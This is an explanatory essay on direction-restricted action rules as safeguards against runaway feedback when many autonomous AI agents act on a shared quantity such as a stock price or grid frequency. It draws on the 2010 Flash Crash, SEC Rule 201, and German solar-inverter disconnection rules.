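# Direction-Restricted Action Rules for Populations of Autonomous AI Agents

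## How many similar agents can push a shared state out of control

A direction-restricted action rule is a safeguard for systems in which many autonomous AI agents act at once on a shared quantity, such as the price of a stock, the load on an electricity grid or the length of a server's queue. The agents may act freely while the quantity stays near its normal level. Once it has moved a set distance away, the rule forbids actions that would move it further and allows actions that would bring it back. American stock markets first adopted a rule of this type in 1938. Such a rule is worth considering for AI agents because a large population of them can drive a shared quantity far from its normal level even when every agent does what its owner asked.

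An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a program that runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes current agents as large language models with software around them that lets them plan a step, act through a tool, observe the outcome and start again. An agent is autonomous to the degree that it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Reid and colleagues point out that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also run such loops. By that broad definition, the trading programs of 2010, whose rules people wrote by hand, were agents too.

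An agent's observations include the effects of other agents' recent actions. These effects reach it through the *aggregate state*, a measured quantity that all the agents' actions jointly move. For example, no single agent sets the price of a stock, but each sale pushes it down a little, and every other agent watching that stock then sees a lower price.

What happens next depends on how the agents react. In *positive feedback*, the reaction pushes the state in the same direction as the original move, as when a price falls, holders sell to limit their losses, and the price falls again. "Positive" refers to the direction, not to whether the result is good. In *negative feedback*, the reaction pushes the other way, as when a lower price attracts buyers. A long server queue can show either, growing if programs that get no answer immediately resend their requests and shrinking if they wait before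 trying again.

### A model with one number in it

Suppose that every agent watches the same price, and that whenever the price falls by one unit, each agent sells just enough to push it down by a further 0.0013 units. With N agents, a fall of one unit then causes a further fall of N × 0.0013 units. This product is the *gain*, written g, which is the size of the next move that agents cause in response to a move of size one.

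next move = g × last move, where g = number of agents × response of each agent

With 1,000 agents, g is 1.3. If an outside event causes a first move of −1, the next moves are −1.3, −1.69 and −2.197. Each move is larger than the last, and the fall never stops. With 700 agents, g is 0.91, and the moves are −1, −0.91, −0.83 and so on, shrinking each time. Their sum approaches the first move divided by (1 − g), which is −1 / 0.09, or about −11.

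| Agents | Gain g | Total fall after ten moves | Where the fall ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.455 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 700 | 0.91 | −6.8 | −11.1 |
| 769 | 0.9997 | −10.0 | about −3,333 |
| 770 | 1.001 | −10.0 | never |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | −42.6 | never |

Doubling the population from 350 to 700 agents makes the final fall in price six times as deep. The fall goes out of control once the gain exceeds one, which happens when this population grows from 769 to 770 agents. Over ten moves, however, an observer couldn't tell those two populations apart by watching the price. The price falls out of control slowly when the gain is just above one, and much faster when it is 1.3.

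In the model, the problem comes from the agents' combined effect, and no agent needs to be faulty. One of these agents, tested alone, would turn a fall of 1 into a fall of 1.0013. That difference is too small to notice, and the behaviour is sensible for an investor who wants to cut losses.

Because g is a sum, it also depends on how alike the agents are. If 300 agents that buy when the price falls, with the same strength, join the 1,000 sellers, the gain drops from 1.3 to 0.91, the same as if 300 sellers had left. Agents that ignore the price add nothing to g. A large population whose members disagree can therefore be more stable than a smaller one whose members all run the same strategy on the same signal. If buyers outweigh sellers, the gain turns negative. At g = −0.5, a first move of −1 is followed by a rebound of 0.5 and then a dip of 0.25, and the price settles at about −0.67, compared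 with −1 from the outside event alone.

The figures are illustrative, and the 0.0013 does not come from market measurements. The model also holds each agent's response constant. In a real crash, sellers run out of things to sell and bargain hunters appear once the price is low enough, so the gain changes and the crash ends. A model with a fixed g can therefore predict whether a fall will feed on itself, but not how deep it will go.

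### A few market terms

The best-documented case of such a fall comes from the stock market, as does most of the evidence on direction-restricted rules, so a few market terms are necessary.

A *bid* is a price at which someone has offered to buy, and an *offer* is a price at which someone has offered to sell. A trade happens when someone else accepts a bid or an offer. If the best bid for a share is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.01, a seller who wants to trade immediately gets $20.00. Once that buyer has bought enough, the next seller has to accept the next lower bid. When few bids are waiting, a modest sale moves the price a long way. A *tick* is the smallest step by which a price can change, here one cent. An *uptick* or *downtick* is a trade at a higher or lower price than the one before.

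In a *short sale*, the seller borrows shares, sells them, and must later buy them back to return them, and profits if the price has dropped. A *futures contract* is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed today. The E-Mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 crash, follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and is worth $50 per index point. With the index at 1,100, one contract represents $55,000 of shares.

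The future and its underlying shares should cost about the same, apart from interest and dividends. *Index arbitrage* means trading on any gap between them. If the future drops to 1,090 while the shares still cost 1,100, an arbitrageur buys the future and sells the shares. These trades close the gap and, within moments, spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

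The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. On the afternoon of May 6, share indexes were already down more than 4% amid worry about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The investor had set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

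High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use computers to buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions for long. By 2:41 they held about 3,300 contracts, more than they wanted, and over the next few minutes they sold about 2,000 as the market fell. Their selling raised trading volume, which made the sell program sell faster because its pace depended on volume.

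By 2:45 other buyers had largely withdrawn and the fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In fourteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% in those fourteen seconds, and more than 5% in the four and a half minutes from 2:41. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss in share values at roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

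Then, at 2:45:28, the futures exchange CME stopped trading for five seconds under a mechanism triggered when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price too far. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME before the US Senate two weeks later, said the E-Mini reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 within three minutes, a gain of nearly 4%. Individual stocks took longer to recover. With so few bids left, some traded for a penny, and regulators counted over 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from those of minutes earlier. By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to sensible levels. Regulators later introduced price bands and trading pauses for individual stocks.

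Duffy told the senators that CME's review had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. That finding did not hold up entirely. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders in the E-Mini on that day and others, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Yet each program did what its designers intended, and the two feedback loops in the official account did not depend on deception. In one, falling prices led fast traders to sell contracts, which pushed prices down further. In the other, rising trading volume led the sell program to sell more, which added to the volume.

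Researchers have also argued over whether the fast traders caused the crash. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found that the traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Both findings fit the model, in which the sell program supplied the first move and the fast traders were part of the gain.

However, the crash does not match the model perfectly. One very large seller did much of the selling, whereas the model has hundreds of small sellers, and the gain rose as bids disappeared. The crash does show that automated traders in a real market can fall into this kind of loop faster than a person can work out what is happening. It also shows that interrupting the loop for a few seconds can be enough to let buyers return.

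### Destabilising dynamics

Hammond and colleagues' report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact, lists seven risk factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. One is *destabilising dynamics*, in which systems that adapt in response to one another produce dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability. The Flash Crash is the report's case study for this factor. The report describes a group of agents as a set of equations for how certain variables change over time. These variables are the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings. If the agents learn, their strategies are variables too, which makes the system much harder to predict.

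Besides runaway falls, the category includes cycles that never settle, chaos (in which tiny differences at the start lead to wholly different outcomes), and agents that perform badly because other agents have changed the conditions they were trained for. It also includes phase transitions, where a small change, such as the arrival of a few new agents, abruptly alters how the whole system behaves. The step from 769 agents to 770 is about the simplest possible example of a phase transition. Direction-restricted rules address the feedback loop, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to help with the other problems.

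Two causes of instability described in the report apply directly to today's agents. The first is speed. Competition rewards agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so more fast agents should mean more instability. The second is similarity. Agents can destabilise a market just by buying or selling at the same moment, because they have similar strategies and read the same signal. Hammond and colleagues warn that this could become far worse if a few leading models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

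Most research on these dynamics has used small abstract games and simple learning programs. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the work, acknowledges that most of the seven risk factors' dynamics "have not yet emerged".

### AI agents at work in 2026

Since that announcement, agents have begun trading for ordinary investors. On 27 May 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents of their choice to a dedicated account. Robinhood (2026) says in *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents* that an agent can reach only the money in that account and may place orders without the customer's input on each one. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million Robinhood customers in total. Robinhood (2026) announced in *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's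 Pocket* that more than 150,000 customers had one by 29 September.

That is about half of one percent of the brokerage's customers, and many of them may have put in very little money. These agents probably can't move the price of a large stock today, but their number is likely to grow. On the same September day, Robinhood unveiled agents built into its own app that trade around the clock. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that millions of users would be able to have one, with a choice between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Having two suppliers behind that many accounts is close to the arrangement that Hammond and colleagues had warned about. Researchers have only recently started to measure how similar the models' decisions are.

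Similar models do not necessarily produce a high gain, because the agents' strategy also matters. One of Robinhood's examples is an agent that buys stocks after they have dropped unusually far and sells them when they recover. Many such agents would steady a price, while many agents told to sell when losses mount would destabilize it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that 400 agents that sell as prices fall deepened a simulated crash the size of 2010's from 9.2% to 17.3%. Nobody outside Robinhood can see which of these strategies is more common among its customers' agents.

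Current safeguards work one account at a time. A Robinhood customer can disconnect an agent with a tap and lose no more than the account holds. The company also warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and says that it does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Wang and Saxena examined seven published trading-agent designs with public code and found that none had a position limit or an automatic exit from losses that was enforced outside the language model. Even perfect controls of this sort would leave a gap, because capping one agent's losses does not restrain the other 149,999 agents. Reid and colleagues make the general point that failures can emerge between agents where no single organisation's controls reach.

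In April 2026 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it was running simulations of AI risk, and that tests of trading agents would focus on "herding" that could amplify selloffs (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", a concern very close to the gain model. Breeden added that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

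The Bank is now running experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks worldwide, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said the work could explore several remedies, such as writing public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Authorities might also need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, to "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty models set off a meltdown. A halt like CME's five-second pause in 2010 stops buyers as well as sellers.

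## What a direction-restricted rule is, and the argument for it

A direction-restricted rule blocks actions in only one direction. When a market price is falling, for example, it bars sales that push the price down further but leaves buyers free to trade. Anyone who writes such a rule must decide which quantity to measure, what value counts as normal, how far from normal is too far, which agents the rule binds, what those agents may still do, and when the rule switches off.

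An American rule on short selling has all six parts. The SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, adopted in 2010, introduced it as Rule 201.

| Part | What it fixes | In Rule 201 |
|---|---|---|
| State measure | the aggregate state to measure | the price of one stock |
| Reference level | the value from which to measure deviation | the previous day's closing price |
| Threshold | the deviation that switches the rule on | a fall of 10% |
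| Restricted class | the agents or kinds of action that the rule binds | short sales |
| Permitted direction | what the restricted class may still do | sell short above the best current bid |
| Release condition | what switches the rule off | the end of the next trading day |

Rule 201 sets the permitted direction by price, allowing short sales only above the best bid while its restriction is in force. A short sale at the best bid uses up a waiting offer to buy, which helps push the price down to the next bid. One offered above the best bid has to wait until a buyer comes up to meet it. People selling shares they own may sell at any price, and the SEC wanted them to reach the remaining bids first.

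The general rule fits in a short formula. Let d be the deviation, meaning the aggregate state minus the reference level, and let e(a) be the effect of an action a on the state. An *amplifying action* pushes the state further from the reference level, so e(a) and d have the same sign and their product is positive. A *dampening action* pushes the state back, and the product is negative. An agent may then choose from the following actions:

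rule off: every action

rule on: every action except those in the restricted class with e(a) × d > 0

The rule switches on when the size of d reaches the threshold and off when the release condition holds. For example, if the price is 6 below its reference level, d is −6. A sale that lowers the price by 0.01 gives a product of +0.06, and the rule bars it. A purchase that raises the price by 0.01 gives −0.06 and is allowed. As written, the formula covers both rises and falls, while Rule 201 applies only to falls.

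If the release condition were only that the price had climbed back over the threshold, the same sellers could immediately push the price down again, and the rule would repeatedly switch on and off. A designer can prevent this by giving the rule a fixed duration, as Rule 201 does, or by keeping it on until the price is well above the threshold.

Control engineers use a related but stricter rule to keep robots and cars out of dangerous states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a function h that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. The controller may choose only inputs under which h falls no faster than a limit, and that limit shrinks to zero at the edge. If the safe region is any price no more than 5 below the reference level, h can be 5 + d, the distance left to the edge. A simple limit lets the price fall by up to 5 a minute when d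 is zero, by up to 1 a minute when d is −4, and not at all when d is −5. When d is −6, the price has to rise. Ames and colleagues show that a system under such a controller stays in the safe region if it starts there, and heads back if noise pushes it out.

A direction-restricted rule gives a population of agents no such guarantee. The engineers' proof assumes a controller that can choose an input strong enough to keep the system safe, but the rule binds only its restricted class and can't require anyone to buy. The rule also doesn't restrict agents until the price reaches the threshold, so a fast-moving price can jump past that level.

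### How much of the response the rule has to remove

The rule's effect depends on its *coverage*, c, the share of the population's amplifying response that it removes. With c at 0.5, the agents sell half as much in response to each fall as they would without the rule. If all of them are sellers, as in the population of 1,000 with a gain of 1.3, the gain also halves.

gain under the rule = g × (1 − c)

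A fall stops feeding on itself once the gain is below one, which requires

c > 1 − 1/g

For a gain of 1.3, the critical coverage is 1 − 1/1.3, or about 23%. Barring 231 of the 1,000 agents is just enough to end a fall, because it leaves 769, and a fall would continue with 770.

Suppose the threshold is −5. With the same first move of −1 as before, the price is −3.99 after three moves and −6.19 after four, so the rule switches on then. Each later move is the previous move multiplied by the new, lower gain.

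| Coverage | Gain under the rule | Where the fall ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | never |
| 20% | 1.04 | never |
| 25% | 0.975 | −91.9 |
| 50% | 0.65 | −10.3 |
| 50%, one move late | 0.65 | −14.3 |
| 75% | 0.325 | −7.2 |
| 100% | 0 | −6.2 |

With 20% coverage, the price is down by 21.3 after ten moves, compared with 42.6 without the rule, but it keeps falling. Coverage of 25% can in principle end the fall, but only after the price drops to −92, so a useful rule needs coverage well above the critical value. How quickly the rule is applied matters about as much as coverage. Applying it one move late makes the price fall 4 units further, a larger effect than reducing coverage from 75% to 50%.

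A lower threshold would trigger the rule earlier in the fall. With the threshold at −2 and coverage of 50%, the price would stop at about −4.7. But ordinary price swings would also trigger the rule more often. When the SEC chose a 10% threshold for Rule 201, its staff checked how often past prices would have reached it. They found that about 4% of the stocks covered would have hit the threshold on an average day between April 2001 and September 2009, and 1.3% in the calm years from 2004 to 2006.

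Epidemiologists use the same formula for vaccination, with the gain replaced by R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, explain that in the simplest models an epidemic can't take off once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune. That is 50% for an R0 of 2 and 67% for an R0 of 3. They add that in one model of a mild form of smallpox in Brazil, vaccinating the best choice of households required a third fewer vaccinations than choosing households at random. A rule aimed at the agents that react most strongly could likewise bind fewer agents, because coverage measures the response removed, not the number of agents.

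Rules will sometimes fail, as vaccines do. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* accounts for vaccine failure by dividing the critical share by the vaccine's effectiveness. With the same adjustment, if half of the barred selling in the example still reaches the price by another route, the restricted class has to account for 46% of the amplifying response instead of 23%.

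Nobody knows what the gain of a large population of AI agents would be, but there is a related estimate for today's markets. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) covers models in which each price change can trigger further ones, and reports that for the E-Mini the average number triggered stayed very close to one for a decade. This average differs from g because it counts price changes in either direction and ignores their size. If g were also normally close to one, a modest rule could end many falls, since the critical coverage is under 5% at a gain of 1.05. But the gain can climb quickly in a crash, as it did in 2010 when bids disappeared, and at a gain of 2 the critical coverage is 50%.

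### How it differs from halts, rate limits and other controls

The leading proposals for AI agents would slow or stop all agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (Google DeepMind, December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single system. They want such agents to trade services in a controlled market whose safeguards include automatic "circuit breakers". Finance has used the term since an official report on the crash of October 1987.

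These circuit breakers would respond to warning signs such as a jump in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking over a resource. The mildest response would be to raise transaction costs or cap requests from the fastest agents or from one part of the market. The most severe would be to pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Reid and colleagues propose similar graduated rate limits and pauses, and compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting action. None of these measures distinguishes between agents that push a quantity away from normal and agents that push it back.

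The distinction matters only if some agents buy during a fall. In the population of 1,000, every agent sells, so removing half of all activity has the same effect as removing half of the selling. A population of 1,500 sellers and 500 buyers, each responding as strongly as before, has the same gain of 1.3, because the sellers contribute 1.95 and the buyers subtract 0.65. The fall again reaches −6.19, but the controls now have different effects.

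A *halt* holds the price at −6.19 for as long as it lasts. A direction-restricted rule with full coverage would stop the sellers but not the buyers, whose response to the last move would raise the price by 1.43, to −4.76. In the model, a halt changes nobody's response, so the fall would resume afterwards. Real halts can do better, because they give people time to check what is happening and bring in new bids. A halt also requires no judgement about which actions are harmful. When the SEC designed Rule 201, it considered a temporary ban on all short selling in a falling stock. It agreed with critics that a ban might cause or worsen disruption, and chose a rule that lets short selling continue above the best bid.

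A *rate limit* caps how often agents may act. If it halves everyone's response, the gain falls from 1.3 to 0.65 and the price ends at −10.3. A direction-restricted rule that halves only the sellers' response lowers the gain to 0.325, and the price ends at −7.2. With buyers present, the critical coverage is (g − 1) divided by the sellers' contribution to the gain, here 0.3/1.95, or about 15%. A rate limit would have to remove 23% of all activity for the same effect. A compulsory delay alone does not change the gain. It spreads the same fall over a longer time, which helps if people or slower buyers use that time to step in.

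A *tax* or added cost discourages actions without forbidding them, so agents with the most at stake still act. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tiny charges on transactions between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades, and acknowledge that these have downsides. They also suggest charging agents for the harm they do to others. A fee charged only on amplifying actions would be a soft version of a direction-restricted rule. Its coverage would be the share of the amplifying response that the fee deters.

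A *position limit* caps how much one agent may hold. It guards against a single very large trader but does little about many small ones. An agent that sells shares it already owns moves further from its limit, so it can sell all of them. The 1,500 sellers in the example could all sell without coming near a limit.

A *price band* applies to trades, whoever makes them. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* gives the example of its American share-index futures, which can't trade more than 7% up or down overnight. Trading stays open at the limit, so a seller can still sell there if somebody will buy. The band therefore limits how far the recorded price can move without removing the pressure to buy or sell, and it shuts out buyers who would buy only below the limit. The CFTC's *Futures Glossary* lists a one-sided version, the "shock absorber", which temporarily bars trading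 below a set price after index futures have fallen sharply.

All of these controls except the position limit and a permanent tax take effect only after trouble starts, which is too late for some kinds of harm. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that in their model, monitoring or intervening while agents are running doesn't change the probability of an irreversible disaster. The result assumes that such controls can't affect when the irreversible action happens, so only measures taken beforehand help. A direction-restricted rule is therefore best suited to quantities that can recover, such as a price or a queue, although a price recovery doesn't reimburse people who sold at the bottom.

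### The argument in five premises

The argument for applying such a rule to AI agents is that it would bring the gain below one while leaving free the agents that steady the system. It depends on five premises:

1. A platform can judge in time whether an action is amplifying or dampening.
2. Restricting one class of actions calms the whole system.
3. Agents do not rush to act before the threshold.
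4. AI agents go wrong in ways that such a rule can catch.
5. A platform can enforce the rule without driving the barred pressure elsewhere.

Coverage depends on how accurately direction is judged, how closely the rule matches what AI agents do, and how well it is enforced. Even with high coverage, the rule would fail if the remaining agents reacted to it by selling more, or if the prospect of the rule made the fall steeper before the rule took effect.

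Judging direction is easy in a stock market because each order is already an order to buy or to sell, and the exchange has the previous day's closing price. Rule 201 requires trading venues to have procedures for stopping a barred short sale before they display or execute it. A computer can check each order as it arrives by comparing its price with the best bid, without working out why the agent wants to sell.

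The main reason to expect that restricting one class will calm the rest is that it lowers the gain. Each sale is a signal to other agents, so preventing some sales shrinks every later move. *Does the "uptick rule" stabilize the stock market?* (Dercole and Radi, 2014) offers some support from a richer model. It simulates traders who predict prices from either a stock's underlying value or its recent trend, and who switch to whichever method has lately earned more. When short sales were allowed only after a price rise, falls below the underlying value became smaller.

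In the same model, the rule could also let prices rise further above the underlying value, because it sometimes kept traders from selling an overpriced stock short. The rule's calming effect faded when traders switched methods very readily, which could matter for software that can change strategy in seconds.

Agents that expect a restriction may rush to act before it applies, which would speed up the fall. This is known as the *magnet effect*. Even a small rush could trigger the rule. At a gain of 0.75, a first move of −1 leads to a fall that ends at −4, short of the threshold. If fear of the restriction raised the gain to 0.85, the fall would be on course for −6.7 and cross the threshold.

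A direction-restricted rule gives fewer agents a motive to rush than a halt does, because buyers lose nothing when it switches on. Under Rule 201, even short sellers can keep trading, at a slightly higher price. The SEC reviewed studies of other market limits, including those on Spanish shares and Japanese futures, and concluded that the most relevant studies did not show a magnet effect, in which traders rush to act as a limit approaches. It acknowledged that some of the studies covered markets unlike the highly automated American one. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger of a circuit breaker on shared resources so that agents can't game it. But a threshold based on a public price is harder to hide once the rule has switched on a few times.

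The rule is meant for situations where many AI agents move the same way at the same time, which shared models make more likely. In a large group of unrelated agents, individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that when agents share an underlying model, part of the risk remains however many agents there are, because one fault can affect them all. Applying the rule also doesn't require understanding the model, because it applies to the order an agent submits, whether that order came from sound analysis, a misread headline or imitation. The closest real case is NYSE Rule 80A, which on volatile days restricted the prices at which computer-driven arbitrage could trade.

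Enforcement looks most promising where every action has to pass through one gate. An exchange can refuse an order, and a server can reject a request, whether or not the agent or its owner cooperates. This matters because an organisation whose agents hold back voluntarily soon loses out to those whose agents don't, as Reid and colleagues point out about shared resources. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, each agent would have a permanent digital identity tied to a legal owner, and every channel to the outside would have its own gate. These measures would make it harder for barred agents to return under another name or act elsewhere.

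Existing markets have many venues, so a direction-restricted rule would have to apply across them. American position limits for commodity futures offer a precedent. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* explains that the federal limits generally apply across exchanges and also to swaps, which are contracts that traders often agree privately. But those limits cap the size of a holding, whereas a direction-restricted rule would have to catch individual orders on every venue within moments of the threshold being reached.

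## When an action counts as dampening

The first premise of the argument is that a platform can judge in time whether an action is amplifying or dampening. That depends on whether "dampening" means going against the recent move or bringing the aggregate state closer to its correct level. In a panic, an action that does one usually does the other. Someone who bought shares at the bottom of the Flash Crash was resisting the fall and also moving prices toward the level they regained by 3 p.m. But when there is a good reason for the price to fall, buying goes against the move and pushes the price away from its correct level.

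### When the price ought to fall

Suppose a share closed yesterday at 100, which is the reference level, and the rule switches on at a deviation of 3. This morning the company lost its largest customer, so the share is now worth 90, but its price has fallen only to 97. A further sale would bring the price closer to 90, but the rule bars the sale because it would push the price further from 100. The rule allows purchases, although anyone who buys at 97 overpays by 7.

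The error comes from the reference level. With a reference level of 100, the deviation d is −3. A sale that lowers the price by 0.01 then counts as amplifying, because the product of d and the price change is +0.03. With a reference level of 90, d is +7 and the product is −0.07, so the same sale counts as dampening.

When an order arrives, the exchange has the current price, past prices, and the order's size and direction, but not the share's true value. If the news about the customer were a false rumour, the share would still be worth 100 and it would be right to bar the sales. But the same orders would arrive at the same price, so the exchange couldn't distinguish the two situations from its records. It could ask agents for their reasons, but an agent that believes a false rumour would give the same reason as one acting on true news. Researchers can tell which of AI traders' actions are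 corrective in a simulated market because they set the true value themselves.

A tick test compares an order only with the latest price move, so it needs no estimate of the correct level. But if the price has crashed to 80 and recovered to 85, the latest move is upward, and a tick test on purchases would hinder the buyers who are bringing the price back. The table shows which action counts as dampening under each meaning, with a reference level of 100.

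| Situation | Against the recent move | Toward the reference level | Toward the true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls to 97 on a false rumour, worth 100 | buying | buying | buying |
| Price falls to 97 on real bad news, worth 90 | buying | buying | selling |
| Price recovers from 80 to 85, worth 100 | selling | buying | buying |

A wrong reference level does more harm the longer it stays in use. If the rule covers every sale, switches off each night and takes the latest closing price as its new reference level, the share can fall only to 97 on the first day, 94 on the second and 91 on the third. It reaches 90 on the fourth day, and everyone who bought in the meantime paid too much. With a threshold of 10 instead of 3, the price could get to 90 on the first morning, but a panic could also push it down that far before the rule took effect.

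### When too many agents correct at once

Actions that the rule permits can drive the price out of control even when the reference level is perfect. In the earlier model, agents responded to the last move. Suppose they respond to the deviation instead, and each of N agents buys or sells just enough to correct 0.005 of it. If they all act at the same time, their combined correction is 0.005N times the deviation.

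next deviation = (1 − 0.005 × N) × last deviation

| Agents | Multiplier | Deviation at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | −6, −3, −1.5, −0.75 |
| 200 | 0 | −6, 0, 0, 0 |
| 300 | −0.5 | −6, +3, −1.5, +0.75 |
| 400 | −1 | −6, +6, −6, +6 |
| 500 | −1.5 | −6, +9, −13.5, +20.25 |

With 500 agents and a price 6 below the reference level, each agent buys enough to raise the price by 0.03, and together they raise it by 15, to 9 above the reference level. They then all sell, and the price drops to 13.5 below. Every action obeyed the rule, because the agents bought only when the price was too low and sold only when it was too high. With more than 400 agents, the swings grow without limit.

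The overshoot depends on agents acting together on an outdated reading. An exchange that handles orders one at a time can check each against the current price. The first 200 purchases would return the price to the reference level, and the rule, if still on, would bar nearly all the rest. But if the rule had a threshold of 5 and switched off once the deviation fell below that, purchases would continue until the price was 5 too high, and the price would then swing between the two thresholds.

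On an electricity grid, agents affect the shared state directly, without an exchange in between. Thousands of devices can act at the same moment, and supply has to match demand at all times. Some grid operators invite companies to help by producing or using more or less power than they had planned. TenneT's *Balancing markets* explains how this works in the Netherlands, where TenneT runs the national grid. A company pays if its departure from plan worsened the national imbalance and receives money if it reduced it. The payments work like a soft direction-restricted rule, with a fee for amplifying actions and a reward for dampening ones.

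*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) used market data from 2023 to simulate what would happen if more batteries joined such a scheme in Belgium. The Belgian operator publishes a price every minute, which reaches companies about two minutes late. Each simulated battery charged or discharged at full power when the price passed a limit set for that battery, without allowing for its own effect on the grid.

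Adding 200 MW of batteries made large imbalances rarer and cut the cost of balancing the grid by about 12.5%. Beyond 200 MW the cost rose again, and from 450 MW it was higher than with no extra batteries. The batteries were overshooting, and the operator had to pay for reserves to counteract the overshoot. The batteries were still profitable at that point, so their owners would have had no financial reason to stop.

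The swings also nearly vanished from the 15-minute averages that determine what companies pay or receive, because a shortage in one minute cancelled a surplus in another. A platform that averages the aggregate state over too long a period could miss an overshoot in the same way and keep rewarding the agents that cause it.

Overshoot can happen with few participants and an ordinary market design. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) models two companies that learn whether to help balance a grid. In a significant fraction of the games, the companies settled on behaviour that turned the original imbalance into one in the opposite direction. Outside simulations, the sudden spread of home batteries trading on the Dutch imbalance price made the system oscillate, according to *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*. Forbidding companies to respond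 may not prevent this. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, found that companies react to imbalance prices even where the law prohibits it, because they profit from doing so.

### The 50.2 hertz problem

The best-documented risk of this kind came from German solar panels. The European grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than people use and falls when they produce less, so it is an aggregate state with a fixed reference level.

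Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explained the origin of the problem in 2012. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on Germany's low-voltage network, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. For a single rooftop this was a dampening action, because switching off reduces a surplus of power. Solar panels produced very little of Germany's electricity when the rules were introduced, but by 2012 the country had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

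According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), about 9 GW could have switched off at once on a sunny day, as much as 9 to 13 large power stations produce, but the European grid's reserve could make up for only 3 GW. *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, put the German capacity with this setting at about 14 GW.

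By ENTSO-E's figures, when a cable exporting 2 GW fails, the power stays in the grid and raises the frequency by up to about 0.135 Hz. At that ratio, a surplus of about 3 GW would bring the frequency to 50.2 Hz. Removing 9 GW would then turn the surplus into a shortage of 6 GW, twice what the reserve could cover. This would multiply the deviation by roughly −2, as 600 agents do in the model.

In normal operation the frequency seldom strays that far, especially around midday, and ENTSO-E saw no severe risk on ordinary days. But a rare accident could push it that far. On 4 November 2006 the European grid split into three parts, and in one of them the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. Wind farms there disconnected and reconnected automatically, which brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E concluded that the same accident would have caused a total blackout with the solar panels in place in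 2012.

The main remedy was to replace the sudden switch-off with a gradual reduction in output. From 2011, new German panels had to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. For older panels, the German government's System Stability Ordinance (*Systemstabilitätsverordnung*, 2012) required network companies to retrofit the inverters, which convert a panel's current for the grid and disconnect it when necessary. Where possible, the companies had to program the inverters to reduce output gradually too.

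Some inverters could only switch fully on or off. The ordinance assigned each of these one of 16 cut-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51 Hz, with the capacity in each region divided evenly among the frequencies. If all 9 GW had used this method, each step would have switched off about 0.56 GW, well within the reserve. An inverter also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to keep it from switching on and off repeatedly. The ordinance exempted systems of 10 kilowatts or less and inverters that would have needed replacing even for this simpler change.

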